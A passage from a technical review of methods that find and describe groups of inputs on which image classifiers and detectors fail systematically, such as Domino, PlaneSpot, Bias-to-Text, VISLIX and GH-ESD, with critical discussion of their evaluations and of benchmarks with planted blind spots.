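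To test the description, the developer has to collect pictures that match it, whether or not the model got them right, and measure the model's accuracy on them.

### Fifteen people and sixty slices

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people's descriptions pass such a test. They trained a model to recognise objects in COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and did not plant any errors. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object, for a total of 60 slices.

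The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. For every slice, they looked at the top 20 photographs, with the errors marked, and wrote one description of the group on which they thought the model did badly. They also selected the photographs that fit the description and rated how hard it was to write. Three people described each slice, giving 180 hypotheses in total.

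To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of the object by similarity to the description. They looked through up to 80 of the closest and kept the first 40 that really matched, without knowing which method had produced the slice or how well the model had done on the photographs. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on this sample was more than 20 points below its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the rest. (The counts in the paper's appendix add up to 138.)

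Of the hypotheses they could check, 35% were correct for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001). PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Random errors can lead to correct hypotheses because a group on which the model does badly makes up a larger share of the errors than of the data.

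The participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs, compared with 9 for the baseline. But hypotheses that fitted more photographs were no more likely to be correct. Among the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot, the rank correlation between fit and correctness was 0.06 (p = 0.60). Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. The selection effect would produce this pattern, because a folder of missed zebras with people is easy to describe whether or not the people contribute to the errors. With about 85 hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.27, which is good evidence against a strong link but doesn't rule out a weak one.

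People also disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. For one slice, everyone wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza". Descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were, which makes the 25% a generous figure. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which allowed only one group per slice. In a pilot study without that limit, people sometimes described two groups at once, such as silhouetted giraffes and giraffes with striped animals.

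The exact percentages depend on how the researchers searched for matching photographs. CLIP tends to return clear, unobstructed views, and the model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways. Both compared the matching photographs with every photograph of the object, but the second searched for photographs that fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone.

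| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with all photographs of the object | Different search, compared with all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order is the same each time, but the share of correct hypotheses for Domino ranges from about half to almost nine in ten. All three checks searched the test photographs that the slices came from, so some failures a participant had already seen may have counted in favour of the description.

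The study is small and covers only one model and five kinds of object, so it cannot show whether Domino would help as much elsewhere. It also cannot show how well a radiologist would describe failures on X-rays or a test engineer would describe failures on roads. These experts know their data much better than a student knows photographs of objects such as broccoli, so they might notice more, but they might also have stronger preconceptions. The p-values probably understate the uncertainty, because the significance tests appear to treat every hypothesis as independent even though each slice has three hypotheses and each participant wrote twelve.

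### Choosing from a list of phrases

Domino can also write the description itself. Eyuboglu and colleagues start with a list of thousands of candidate phrases, which need not come from the dataset. Domino embeds them in the same space as the images and returns the phrase t that maximises

$$z_t \cdot \left(\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}\right)$$

where z_t is the embedding of the phrase, z̄_slice is the average embedding of the slice, and z̄_class is the average embedding of the most common class in the slice.

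Without subtracting the class average, the best-matching phrase would often be the name of the class. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for how dog-like something is and the second for how white it is. A slice of white dogs averages (0.9, 0.8), and dogs in general average (0.9, 0.2). The phrase "dog" is (1, 0) and "white" is (0, 1). The dot product of each phrase with the slice average is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.8 for "white". After subtracting the class average, the slice becomes (0, 0.6), so "dog" scores 0 and "white" scores 0.6.

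Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on photographs with known weak slices. The slice's name or a synonym ranked first for 34.7% of rare subgroups, 41.0% of misleading correlations and 39.0% of mislabelled subgroups. It was in the top ten for 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% respectively. Ranking the right phrase first among thousands more than a third of the time is impressive, but a developer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the ten is right, and in over 40% of cases none is.

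Domino can only return a phrase that is on its list. If the list didn't include "tow truck" or something close to it, Domino would return the nearest available phrase, perhaps "truck". Domino is also subject to the selection effect. Its formula compares the slice with the average of its class, so a slice of missed zebras with people would get the phrase "people" whether or not the model succeeds on other zebras with people.

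### Collecting words from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, criticise fixed lists because they limit a search to biases that somebody already suspects. Their method, Bias-to-Text, takes its words from captions instead. It gathers every picture of one class that the model got wrong, runs a captioning model on them, and extracts the most common keywords. For each keyword a it then uses CLIP to compute

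$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where sim is the average similarity between the word and a set of pictures, D_wrong holds the pictures of the class that the model got wrong, and D_correct holds those it got right.

The second term gives some protection against the selection effect. In the zebra example, people appear in 40 of the 100 misclassified pictures and 360 of the 900 correctly classified ones, which is 40% of each, so "people" would score about zero. This works because Bias-to-Text uses all the errors in a class, whereas Domino's phrase describes a slice that the method selected.

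On Waterbirds, "bird" and "species" scored near zero for the water bird class, while "bamboo", which is more specific than the dataset's background label "land", scored 2.85. For blond people in CelebA, the method returned "man". Kim and colleagues also ran it on models where nobody had planted a bias. A model trained on ImageNet labelled ants as bees when there were flowers in the picture. It also failed on wardrobes from low-income countries (keyword "cave") and on toilet seats (keyword "hole").

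These words need interpretation. The wardrobes were in dark rooms that resembled caves, and "hole" referred to squat toilets. In a test with artificial frost on the pictures, the keyword was "window", because frosted pictures look like views through a window. A developer who took "window" literally would collect the wrong pictures.

Kim and colleagues report that the score tracks how badly the model does on pictures matching the keyword, with a correlation of −0.95. This is weaker support than it seems. They measure performance by how well a picture's similarity to the keyword separates right predictions from wrong ones, and the score is the average difference in that similarity between the same two sets of pictures. The two numbers would be closely related for almost any keyword, so a proper test would use new pictures.

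### Collecting words from medical reports

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) uses the reports that radiologists have already written about X-rays, along with the metadata that the equipment records. The method turns the metadata into short phrases, embeds the image, report and metadata with one medical vision-language model, and clusters the embeddings with Domino's mixture model.

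They then look for words typical of the failures. For each word, they compute TF-IDF, which is high when a word occurs often in one text but in few others. They average it over the errors in the slice and subtract its average over correctly classified X-rays of the same class. The words with the largest differences become candidate explanations, which they compare with the images using a check like the one in Bias-to-Text.

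Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray models and repeated each experiment 100 times on resampled data:

| Planted weakness | Characteristic words in the result |
|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs in patients with medical devices | "tube", "line" |
| Enlarged hearts seen from the side | "lateral" |
| Abnormal frontal X-rays, 30% of them mislabelled in training | "portable" |

In practice, the last word, "portable", indicates a frontal X-ray. A developer who didn't know this might think the word was a mistake, or start looking for a fault in portable machines. When Liu and colleagues analysed all the test X-rays together, without clustering them first, the only distinctive word for this weakness was "normal".

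The side-view result is less impressive than it looks, because the metadata record the view and a search of the recorded attributes would probably have found the same weakness. Clustering on metadata alone had a precision at 10 of 0.91, against 0.62 for images alone. For the mislabelled X-rays, more than half of the runs on metadata alone produced no valid slice. The method also returned up to five slices per run, and Liu and colleagues evaluated the one that best matched the planted weakness, whereas a hospital that didn't know the weakness would have to read them all.

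The vocabulary is limited to what radiologists write down and machines record, so it works well for chest drains but is poorly suited to image properties that affect only a neural network's predictions.

A failure is harder to describe when it is caused by something missing from the image. The dangerous error with chest drains occurs in patients who don't have one, and a caption or report is unlikely to list everything absent from an image. Liu and colleagues did not face this problem with devices, because their training data associated devices with healthy lungs, so the patients the model failed on had them. *LADDER* (2024) defines the error slice by absence. It looks for an attribute where the model does much worse on members of a class that lack it than on the class as a whole. One example is collapsed lungs without chest tubes. The words must then come from comparing the failures with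 images the model gets right.

*LADDER* reports higher precision than its rivals, especially on medical images. In a later comparison, LADDER did worse than Domino on Waterbirds and CelebA but better on a third set of photographs. That comparison took most of its figures from the original papers, whose experiments may differ, so the ranking isn't reliable.

### Questioning each error

VISLIX, a tool by Yan and colleagues, explains object detectors' errors in free text. An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises, so it can miss a real car or report one that isn't there. For each error, VISLIX crops the box and its surroundings. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers fixed questions about the crops, such as what the main object is, what the weather is like and whether anything blocks the view. GPT-3.5 then generates up to ten follow-up questions for LLaVA and condenses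 the answers into an explanation of the error. To describe a whole cluster, GPT-3.5 summarises the explanations closest to the cluster's average, which leaves out some unusual ones.

VISLIX does not limit its vocabulary to a list of phrases, but its fixed questions influence which words it uses. It asks about the weather even when the picture shows a chair indoors.

Six engineers and researchers with experience in automated driving tried the tool on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. One cluster for the car detector consisted mostly of airport scenes, and according to the explanation, the model mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars. The experts agreed, but one also noticed that in some pictures the detector had found a real car that the labeller had missed. Two experts thought the explanations could be superficial and fail to give the specific reason for an error.

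Some of VISLIX's explanations were wrong. Its explanation for one cluster was that the detector mistook towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector found only part of the dog, or that the towels and pillows hid the rest. Most of the explanations for single errors were sound, but they included both partial detection and towels, and GPT-3.5 seems to have connected the two incorrectly in the summary. A developer who read only the summary would try to fix the wrong problem.

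The experts could also test their own ideas. One had noticed snow in some pictures, so he searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted the threshold until the results included five false detections and eight missed cars. VISLIX gave this group a precision of 0.38 (the share of reported cars that were real) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars that the detector found). Across all the validation pictures, precision was about 0.80 and recall about 0.78, based on the counts in the paper.

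This is weaker evidence that snow is a problem than it looks, because the figures imply that the group contained only three correctly detected cars. VISLIX compares the query with its stored explanations, which it writes only for errors. It adds a correct detection only if that detection's embedding is close to one of the errors, so a clearly visible car in snow that the detector found easily might not count. The search therefore repeats the selection effect, and a fair test would have to include every car in snow.

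Yan and colleagues also retrained the person detector on training pictures that resembled eight weak slices. Choosing the pictures by their similarity to the written descriptions raised average precision from 75.4% to 78.5%, and choosing them by image similarity raised it to 78.8%. The same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. The descriptions evidently retrieved useful pictures. But they seem to have measured the improvement on the same validation pictures in which the experts had found the weaknesses, so it may be smaller on new ones.

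### Proposing hypotheses and testing them

All of these methods start from errors and then describe them in words. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead lists possible weaknesses first and then tests each one on the data. It covers object detection and segmentation, in which a model marks the exact outline of each object.

The hypotheses come from two sources. The first is the general knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model that receives a short description of the task, but no images, and lists reasons why a model might fail at it. For bicycle detection, these might include "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night". The second source is the dataset. A vision-language model captions a sample of image regions, and a language model extracts recurring attributes from the captions, such as what is hiding an object, and turns them into more hypotheses.

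A vision-language model then receives each hypothesis together with the location of an object and has to answer yes or no. Its internal scores for the two words, z(yes) and z(no), give a matching score:

$$c = \frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})} + e^{z(\text{no})}}$$

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, the model under test should make more errors on the objects that match it more closely. GH-ESD takes the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, and moves a window along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line to the errors as a function of the score. It accepts the hypothesis if the slope in any window is greater than 0.2.

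This test rejected "very distant cars" because the errors did not rise consistently with the score. It accepted descriptions of dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that will not close. Zhang and colleagues test for a trend because a high error rate alone can result from a vision-language model matching the wrong objects.

The test considers correct predictions as well as errors, which is its main advantage over describing a cluster. But taking the steepest window makes it easy to pass. If a window contains five objects with scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and the model gets only the last one wrong, the slope is 4, twenty times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. This version seems preferable, since it did about as well on their benchmark, with an F1 score of 0.78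 against 0.77, and its results were stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

The trend test could also reject a real weakness. Suppose a detector misses 60% of cars at night and 5% by day, and every car at night gets a matching score close to 0.99. The night scores then barely vary, so there is little trend to detect, and the cut-off at 0.5 removes the daytime cars needed for comparison. Comparing error rates directly would find this weakness. On average, the trend test improved the F1 score by only 3.7% over a threshold on the error rate.

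Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD to evaluate the method. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model on about 12,000 public photographs and collected the errors. Three senior researchers studied the errors and defined 42 weak groups, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each group.

On the detection groups, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73. The best rival, HiBug2, which tags each object and searches combinations of tags, had 0.63. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% matched a group that the researchers had defined, and together they covered 90% of those groups. Of HiBug2's 3,666 combinations, 36% matched, covering 71%. Sentences can express relations that tags cannot. The tags "bicycle" and "hidden" do not convey that a person is hiding the bicycle, and no short list of tags describes a dumpster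 that resembles a truck. On segmentation, GH-ESD averaged 0.81, but it scored zero on surfboards on land.

The evaluation favours GH-ESD in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro both generated the hypotheses and judged whether they matched a group. Zhang and colleagues also replaced every prediction outside the 42 groups with the correct answer, so the benchmark contains no unrelated errors that might mislead a method. A method would get no credit for finding a real weakness that the three researchers had overlooked.

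Most of the performance came from hypotheses that the language model drew from its general knowledge. Precision at 10 was 0.62 with only those hypotheses and 0.21 with only the hypotheses from captions. It is a separate question whether a weakness that a language model can list in advance counts as a discovery.

A verified description can be useful beyond the data that produced it. Zhang and colleagues found photographs in the COCO training set that matched the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person", then retrained a detector with more weight on its weak groups. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on all the photographs with bicycles. Some of the gain may come from the learning rate, which was five times as high in the weighted training.

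The test also needs enough matching examples. "Cars occluded severely by trees" is a plausible weakness for any car detector, but the photographs contained too few such cars for GH-ESD to confirm it or rule it out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss a failure that is rare in the evaluation data, however well it is described.

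## How often the methods recover planted blind spots

Testing a description on new photographs shows whether one suspected blind spot is real, but not how many others the search missed. A method's recall is the share of a model's blind spots that it finds, and computing it requires a complete list of them. Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically compile this list for a model trained on real data, because it would mean checking every group of images that a person could describe. COCO's labels cover 80 kinds of object, and the presence or absence of those objects alone defines about 10³⁸ groups. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard way to evaluate the methods.

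Some researchers compare the error rates of the slices that each method returns. For example, *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (2024) reports an average error rate of 47.39% on its ImageNet slices, a few points higher than on the slices from Domino. A high error rate is weak evidence that a slice is a systematic blind spot, because any set of misclassified pictures has an error rate of 100%, even if the pictures have nothing else in common.

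Researchers have no list of a model's true blind spots to check a method against, so they plant some. They train a model in a way that should make it fail on a group they choose, confirm that it does, and then count how often a method finds that group.

### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind. Each setting had a dataset, a model trained on it, and labels showing which inputs belonged to the planted slice. The data were photographs from CelebA and ImageNet, chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and 12-second EEG recordings of brain activity, in which the model had to detect seizures.

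| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

The three slice types match the causes of failure from their survey. For a rare slice, they removed examples of one subclass until it made up 1% to 10% of its class. For a noisy-label slice, they mislabeled each member of a subclass with a probability between 1% and 30%.

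For a correlation slice, they sampled the data so that the label had a chosen correlation α with some other attribute. If n₁ inputs have the label and n₂ have the attribute, the number that should have both is

$$n_{\text{both}} = \alpha\,(n-1)\,s_1 s_2 + \frac{n_1 n_2}{n}$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no variables. Suppose half of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and half show a chest drain, so both standard deviations are 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 requires 450 X-rays with both, 450 with neither, 50 collapsed lungs without a drain and 50 drains without a collapsed lung. The last two groups, 100 X-rays in all, are the planted slice.

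The paper reports α values from 0.2 to 0.8, but it gives the standard deviation as μ(1 − μ), which is the variance. In this example, the error would produce 300 X-rays with both and a true correlation of only 0.2. If the code contains the same error, the planted correlations were weaker than the paper reports.

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a separate network on each dataset and kept the setting only if the planted slice was an error slice. Their main score is the precision at 10 of the returned slice that best matches the planted one. They count a planted slice as recovered if any returned slice matches it with precision above a fixed threshold.

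Domino recovered 36% of the 1,235 slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. These percentages mostly reflect results on photographs, which make up 80% of the settings. Correlation slices make up 57% of the settings, and on these, simply sorting examples by true and predicted label did better than Domino's clustering.

A trained model may also have real blind spots that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with simulated predictions. On photographs, the simulated model was wrong 60% of the time inside the planted slice and 25% of the time elsewhere, with the other errors scattered at random. A slice with 5% of the data would then contain about 11% of the errors, so picking errors at random would give a precision of 0.11. Domino's average precision at 10 was 0.57 on photographs and 0.70 on EEG recordings.

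A method's top ten pictures can all belong to the planted slice and still mislead. Plumb and colleagues noticed that when the planted slice was "people wearing glasses", Domino's top pictures showed men wearing glasses, and when it was "smiling people", they showed smiling women. These pictures get a perfect score, but a developer might conclude that the model is biased by gender.

### SpotCheck

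Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck so that the complete list of blind spots is known. It draws simple pictures containing squares, rectangles, circles or text, and the model has to detect whether there is a square. In each dataset, six to eight features vary at random between two values, such as blue or orange and solid or striped. A blind spot is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a noisy background, an orange striped square and text. A five-feature blind spot therefore covers roughly one picture in 32, and a seven-feature one roughly one in 128.

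The experiment used 100 models, each with one to three blind spots planted by mislabeling every training picture in them. Accuracy was about 99% outside the blind spots and close to zero inside them, so the models had no other large weakness that the features could describe.

Their metrics ask whether the returned groups would lead a person to the right conclusion. A returned group belongs to a planted blind spot if at least a share λ_p of its pictures come from it. The method covers a blind spot if all the groups that belong to it together contain at least a share λ_r of its pictures. Then

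$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{\text{planted blind spots covered}}{\text{planted blind spots}}, \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{returned groups that belong to none}}{\text{returned groups}}$$

Both thresholds were 0.8 for the synthetic pictures. Suppose the pet classifier has two planted blind spots, 100 white dogs and 50 black cats, and a method returns four groups that don't overlap.

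| Returned group | Size | White dogs | Black cats | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0 | White dogs (90%) |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0 | White dogs (89%) |
| C | 30 | 0 | 27 | Black cats (90%) |
| D | 40 | 0 | 20 | Neither (50%) |

Groups A and B together contain 85 of the 100 white dogs, so the method covers that blind spot. Several groups can count together toward one blind spot because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. Group C contains only 54% of the black cats, so the method doesn't cover that blind spot. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/4.

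These metrics work only if there is one sensible way to divide a model's failures into blind spots. Suppose a classifier fails on every dog that is white or wears a costume, and that half the dogs are white and half of each colour wear costumes. The blind spots could be listed as "white dogs" and "other dogs in costumes", or as "dogs in costumes" and "white dogs without costumes". Both lists describe the same failures. But if the first is used for scoring, a method that returns the second has a discovery rate of zero, because "dogs in costumes" is split evenly between the two groups on the first list and "white dogs without costumes" contains only half of the white dogs. SpotCheck avoids this by requiring any two blind spots in a model to have different values for at least two of the same features. Blind spots in an ordinary model may not meet this requirement, so two people who knew every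 failing input might still disagree about how many there are.

### Results on drawings and photographs

Plumb and colleagues tested Spotlight, Domino, Barlow and their own PlaneSpot, allowing each to return up to ten groups. Barlow fits a decision tree to the activations of a separate network. They repeated the test on COCO photographs, where the model had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture and the planted blind spots were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". A smaller test used Open Images, where the model had to tell birds from other animals and each blind spot was one kind of bird.

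| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The drop from synthetic pictures to COCO is larger than it looks, because Plumb and colleagues lowered the precision and coverage thresholds to 0.5 for COCO. On Open Images they used 0.5 for precision and 0.3 for coverage. Even though up to half of a group's pictures could be irrelevant, the best method on COCO still missed about half of the planted blind spots. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two averages as independent, so it could be due to chance.

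The low false discovery rates deserve some caution because Plumb and colleagues computed them only for models on which a method found at least one blind spot, and only over the highest-ranked groups it needed to do so. Barlow's 0.03 therefore leaves out the models on which it found none. No false discovery rate exists for COCO, because a returned group that matches no planted blind spot might be a real one.

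Domino came third on the drawings and second on the photographs, probably in part because its CLIP embedding suits photographs better than drawings. When Plumb and colleagues replaced that embedding with the tested model's own activations, Domino's discovery rate on the drawings rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

### What made discovery harder

Every method did worse as the number of blind spots in a model rose from one to three, and the false discovery rate rose. Discovery also declined as blind spots were added on COCO, in a separate set of 82 models whose blind spots were all single kinds of object. Domino's benchmark plants only one blind spot in each model, as Plumb and colleagues note, so its scores are probably too optimistic for a real model with several. They also cite work in which repairing one blind spot made a model worse on others, so a developer who finds one of three may do harm by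 fixing it.

More specific blind spots were harder for all four methods to find on COCO, and for all but Spotlight on the drawings. For example, "elephants with people" is harder to find than "zebras", presumably because it has fewer pictures and looks more like the pictures around it. All four methods were also worse at finding blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the tested model's activations, were less sensitive to the kind of feature that defined a blind spot than the two methods that use outside embeddings.

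Each method also has a setting that someone has to choose, and the choice changes the results a great deal. Plumb and colleagues tuned each one on 20 extra models:

| Method | Setting | Discovery rate at different values |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum share of the data | 0.49 at 0.5%, 0.88 at 1%, 0.88 at 2%, 0.48 at 4% |
| Domino | Weight γ on labels and predictions | 0.48 at 5, 0.72 at 10, 0.70 at 15, 0.60 at 20 |
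| PlaneSpot | Weight w on confidence | 0.57 at 0, 0.95 at 0.025, 0.88 at 0.05, 0.87 at 0.1 |

Choosing the minimum spotlight size by how many blind spots it recovers requires knowing the blind spots in advance. A developer with an ordinary model can't see that a minimum of 4% finds about half as many as a minimum of 2%. There may also be no single best minimum. Spotlight did equally well on average at 1% and 2%, but the two settings differed considerably in how well they found blind spots of different specificity. This makes sense because a spotlight that must cover 2% of the images can't isolate a group that makes up 1%.

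### Why the methods merge separate blind spots

For every planted blind spot that a method failed to cover, Plumb and colleagues checked what happened to its pictures. They call a picture "merged" if its group consists almost entirely of planted failures but mixes several blind spots, and "impure" if its group contains too many pictures from outside any blind spot. The rest were either in a correct group that was too small or missing from the results.

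| Method | In a correct group | Merged | Impure | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 15% | 39% | 44% | 2% |
| Spotlight | 46% | 33% | 4% | 13% |
| Domino | 38% | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 57% | 42% | 0% |

A method could merge blind spots because the embedding places them on top of each other or because of the algorithm that draws the groups. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten models with the most merging. For eight of the models, a person could easily see the blind spots as separate clusters, so the merging in those cases came from the algorithm.

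A likely explanation is that the signal that separates failures from successes also makes the failures look alike. In every planted failure in this test, the picture contains a square and the model predicts that it doesn't. The true label and the prediction are therefore the same for all of them, and at γ = 10 those two terms in Domino's formula can outweigh a considerable distance in the embedding. PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate is also near zero in every blind spot. Removing it (w = 0) lowers the discovery rate to 0.57, because the methods need the error signal to find the failures at all.

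Something similar seems to happen when the blind spots aren't planted. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino to compare it with their own search, its top slice contained 64% of all the model's missed detections. They judged a slice that large unlikely to be actionable.

### Newer comparisons

PlaneSpot was the best method on SpotCheck but came last when Yu and colleagues reran it on Domino's benchmark. Its precision at 10 there was 26% on correlation slices, 18% on rare slices and 29% on noisy-label slices.

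The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because the outside embedding may have held PlaneSpot back and because the better method depends partly on the number of blind spots. In the COCO experiments, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad blind spot, and PlaneSpot did better when there were several. Developers could therefore reasonably choose different methods depending on how many blind spots they expect.

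Besides their test on concept-bottleneck models, Konforti and colleagues ran the methods competing with CB-SLICE, including HiBug2, on ordinary networks trained on the same four datasets. Each cell below gives the precision at 10, then the share of the whole returned group that belongs to the known weak group.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
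| CelebA | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.10 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.11 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

On Waterbirds, half of the top ten pictures in Domino's group belonged to the planted blind spot, but only 5% of the whole group did. A developer who looked at the top ten might guess the problem, but one who retrained on the whole group would mostly be using irrelevant pictures. HiBug2's scores on the two measures are much closer together, and it beats Domino on the whole-group measure in three of the four datasets.

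The newer methods score higher, but they still miss a large share of the planted blind spots. It is also hard to say which method is best, because the designers of a competing method ran each of these four comparisons, and their own method scored best every time. Spotlight had a discovery rate of 0.79 on SpotCheck but a precision near zero on MNIST-Sum, so a score on one test is a poor guide to performance on another.

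### Planted and natural blind spots

Few natural blind spots arise because somebody mislabelled every example of a group. Plumb and colleagues chose this method because the alternatives failed. They tried each on 50 SpotCheck models:

| How they treated the group in training | Models that learned all the intended blind spots |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels on all of its pictures | 50 of 50 |
| Wrong labels on half, at random | 36 of 50 |
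| Wrong labels on 30%, at random | 5 of 50 |
| Left the group out | 0 of 50 |

The noise results are what we would expect. If 30% of a group's labels are wrong, a model that fits them as well as possible gives the right label a score of 0.7 and still predicts it. At 50%, the score is near 0.5 and the model's predictions are close to guesses, so its errors are mostly known unknowns. Only consistent mislabelling reliably produces the confident, systematic errors that make up unknown unknowns. The noisy-label settings in Domino's benchmark stop at 30%, so the model probably makes these errors with low confidence, unless it memorised the wrong labels.

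Leaving a group out of the training data had no effect because SpotCheck's features vary independently, so only the square itself predicts the label. The pet classifier failed on white dogs because they were missing from its training data and coat colour offered a shortcut. Domino's correlation slices are closer to the pet classifier's situation than anything in SpotCheck.

Mislabelling may also make the blind spots easier to find. A model has to learn to recognise orange striped squares to get them wrong and all others right, so its activations will separate them from the others. A model that relies on coat colour instead places white dogs among white cats. SpotCheck therefore probably overstates how well PlaneSpot and Spotlight work, because both search the model's own activations. I expect their discovery rates to be lower on natural blind spots caused by a shortcut, though nobody has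 measured this directly.

On photographs, planting is less reliable even with consistent mislabelling. Plumb and colleagues trained 90 COCO models for their main test and kept the 65 that had learned every intended blind spot. The more blind spots they tried to plant, the less often the models learned the specific ones, so the models they kept contain too many broad, easy targets. A planted blind spot can also hide a narrower one. A model that does badly on zebras might be failing only on distant zebras, and a method that correctly returned only those would score poorly. In all these tests, the researchers could plant blind spots only in groups that existing annotations describe.

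Plumb and colleagues also examined blind spots that earlier researchers had reported in models with ordinary training, inspecting two-dimensional maps of the models' activations by hand. Some were much less tidy than planted ones. Ties without people, for example, formed separate clusters, including ties on cats and ties on teddy bears, so a person would have to combine several groups to see the general problem. Frisbees without dogs or people appeared as scattered outliers, which a method that looks for dense clusters would probably miss. Other blind spots had no clear edge, and the model's confidence fell gradually towards them.

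Reported blind spots can be wrong. Earlier work suggested that an ImageNet model recognises a tench, a kind of fish, by the hands holding it, which implies that it should fail on any tench that nobody is holding. Plumb and colleagues collected new pictures from the web and found that the model was right on 40 of 40 held fish, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. The model may be weaker on fish underwater, but a gap of five pictures in 40 is barely enough to show this.

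## Generating inputs that make a model fail

Searching a fixed test set can only find failures that the set contains. If one road picture in 50,000 shows a towed car, a random test set of 10,000 pictures has only an 18% chance of including one, and no algorithm can form a group from a single picture. GH-ESD had this problem with cars behind trees, where it could neither confirm nor rule out a weakness. Collecting more pictures at random is slow because the model already handles most of them.

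Another family of methods looks for new inputs, in a loop:

1. Propose a description, such as "a stop sign in snow".
2. Get inputs that fit it, either from a generator or from a very large collection.
3. Run the model on them.
4. Keep the inputs that the model gets wrong.
5. Use these failures to propose the next description.

The same loop can drive a simulator that tests cars or robots. For a classifier, the aim is to find a description that produces new inputs with a higher error rate than the class in general. Calculating both rates over correct predictions as well as errors protects against the selection effect.

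### Drawing new pictures from captions of the failures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automate almost the whole process of finding a classifier's failures. They give Imagen, a text-to-image model, a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", which also supplies the true label for the generated images. To leave out near misses, they count an error only if the classifier's top three labels include neither the true label nor a close relative of it.

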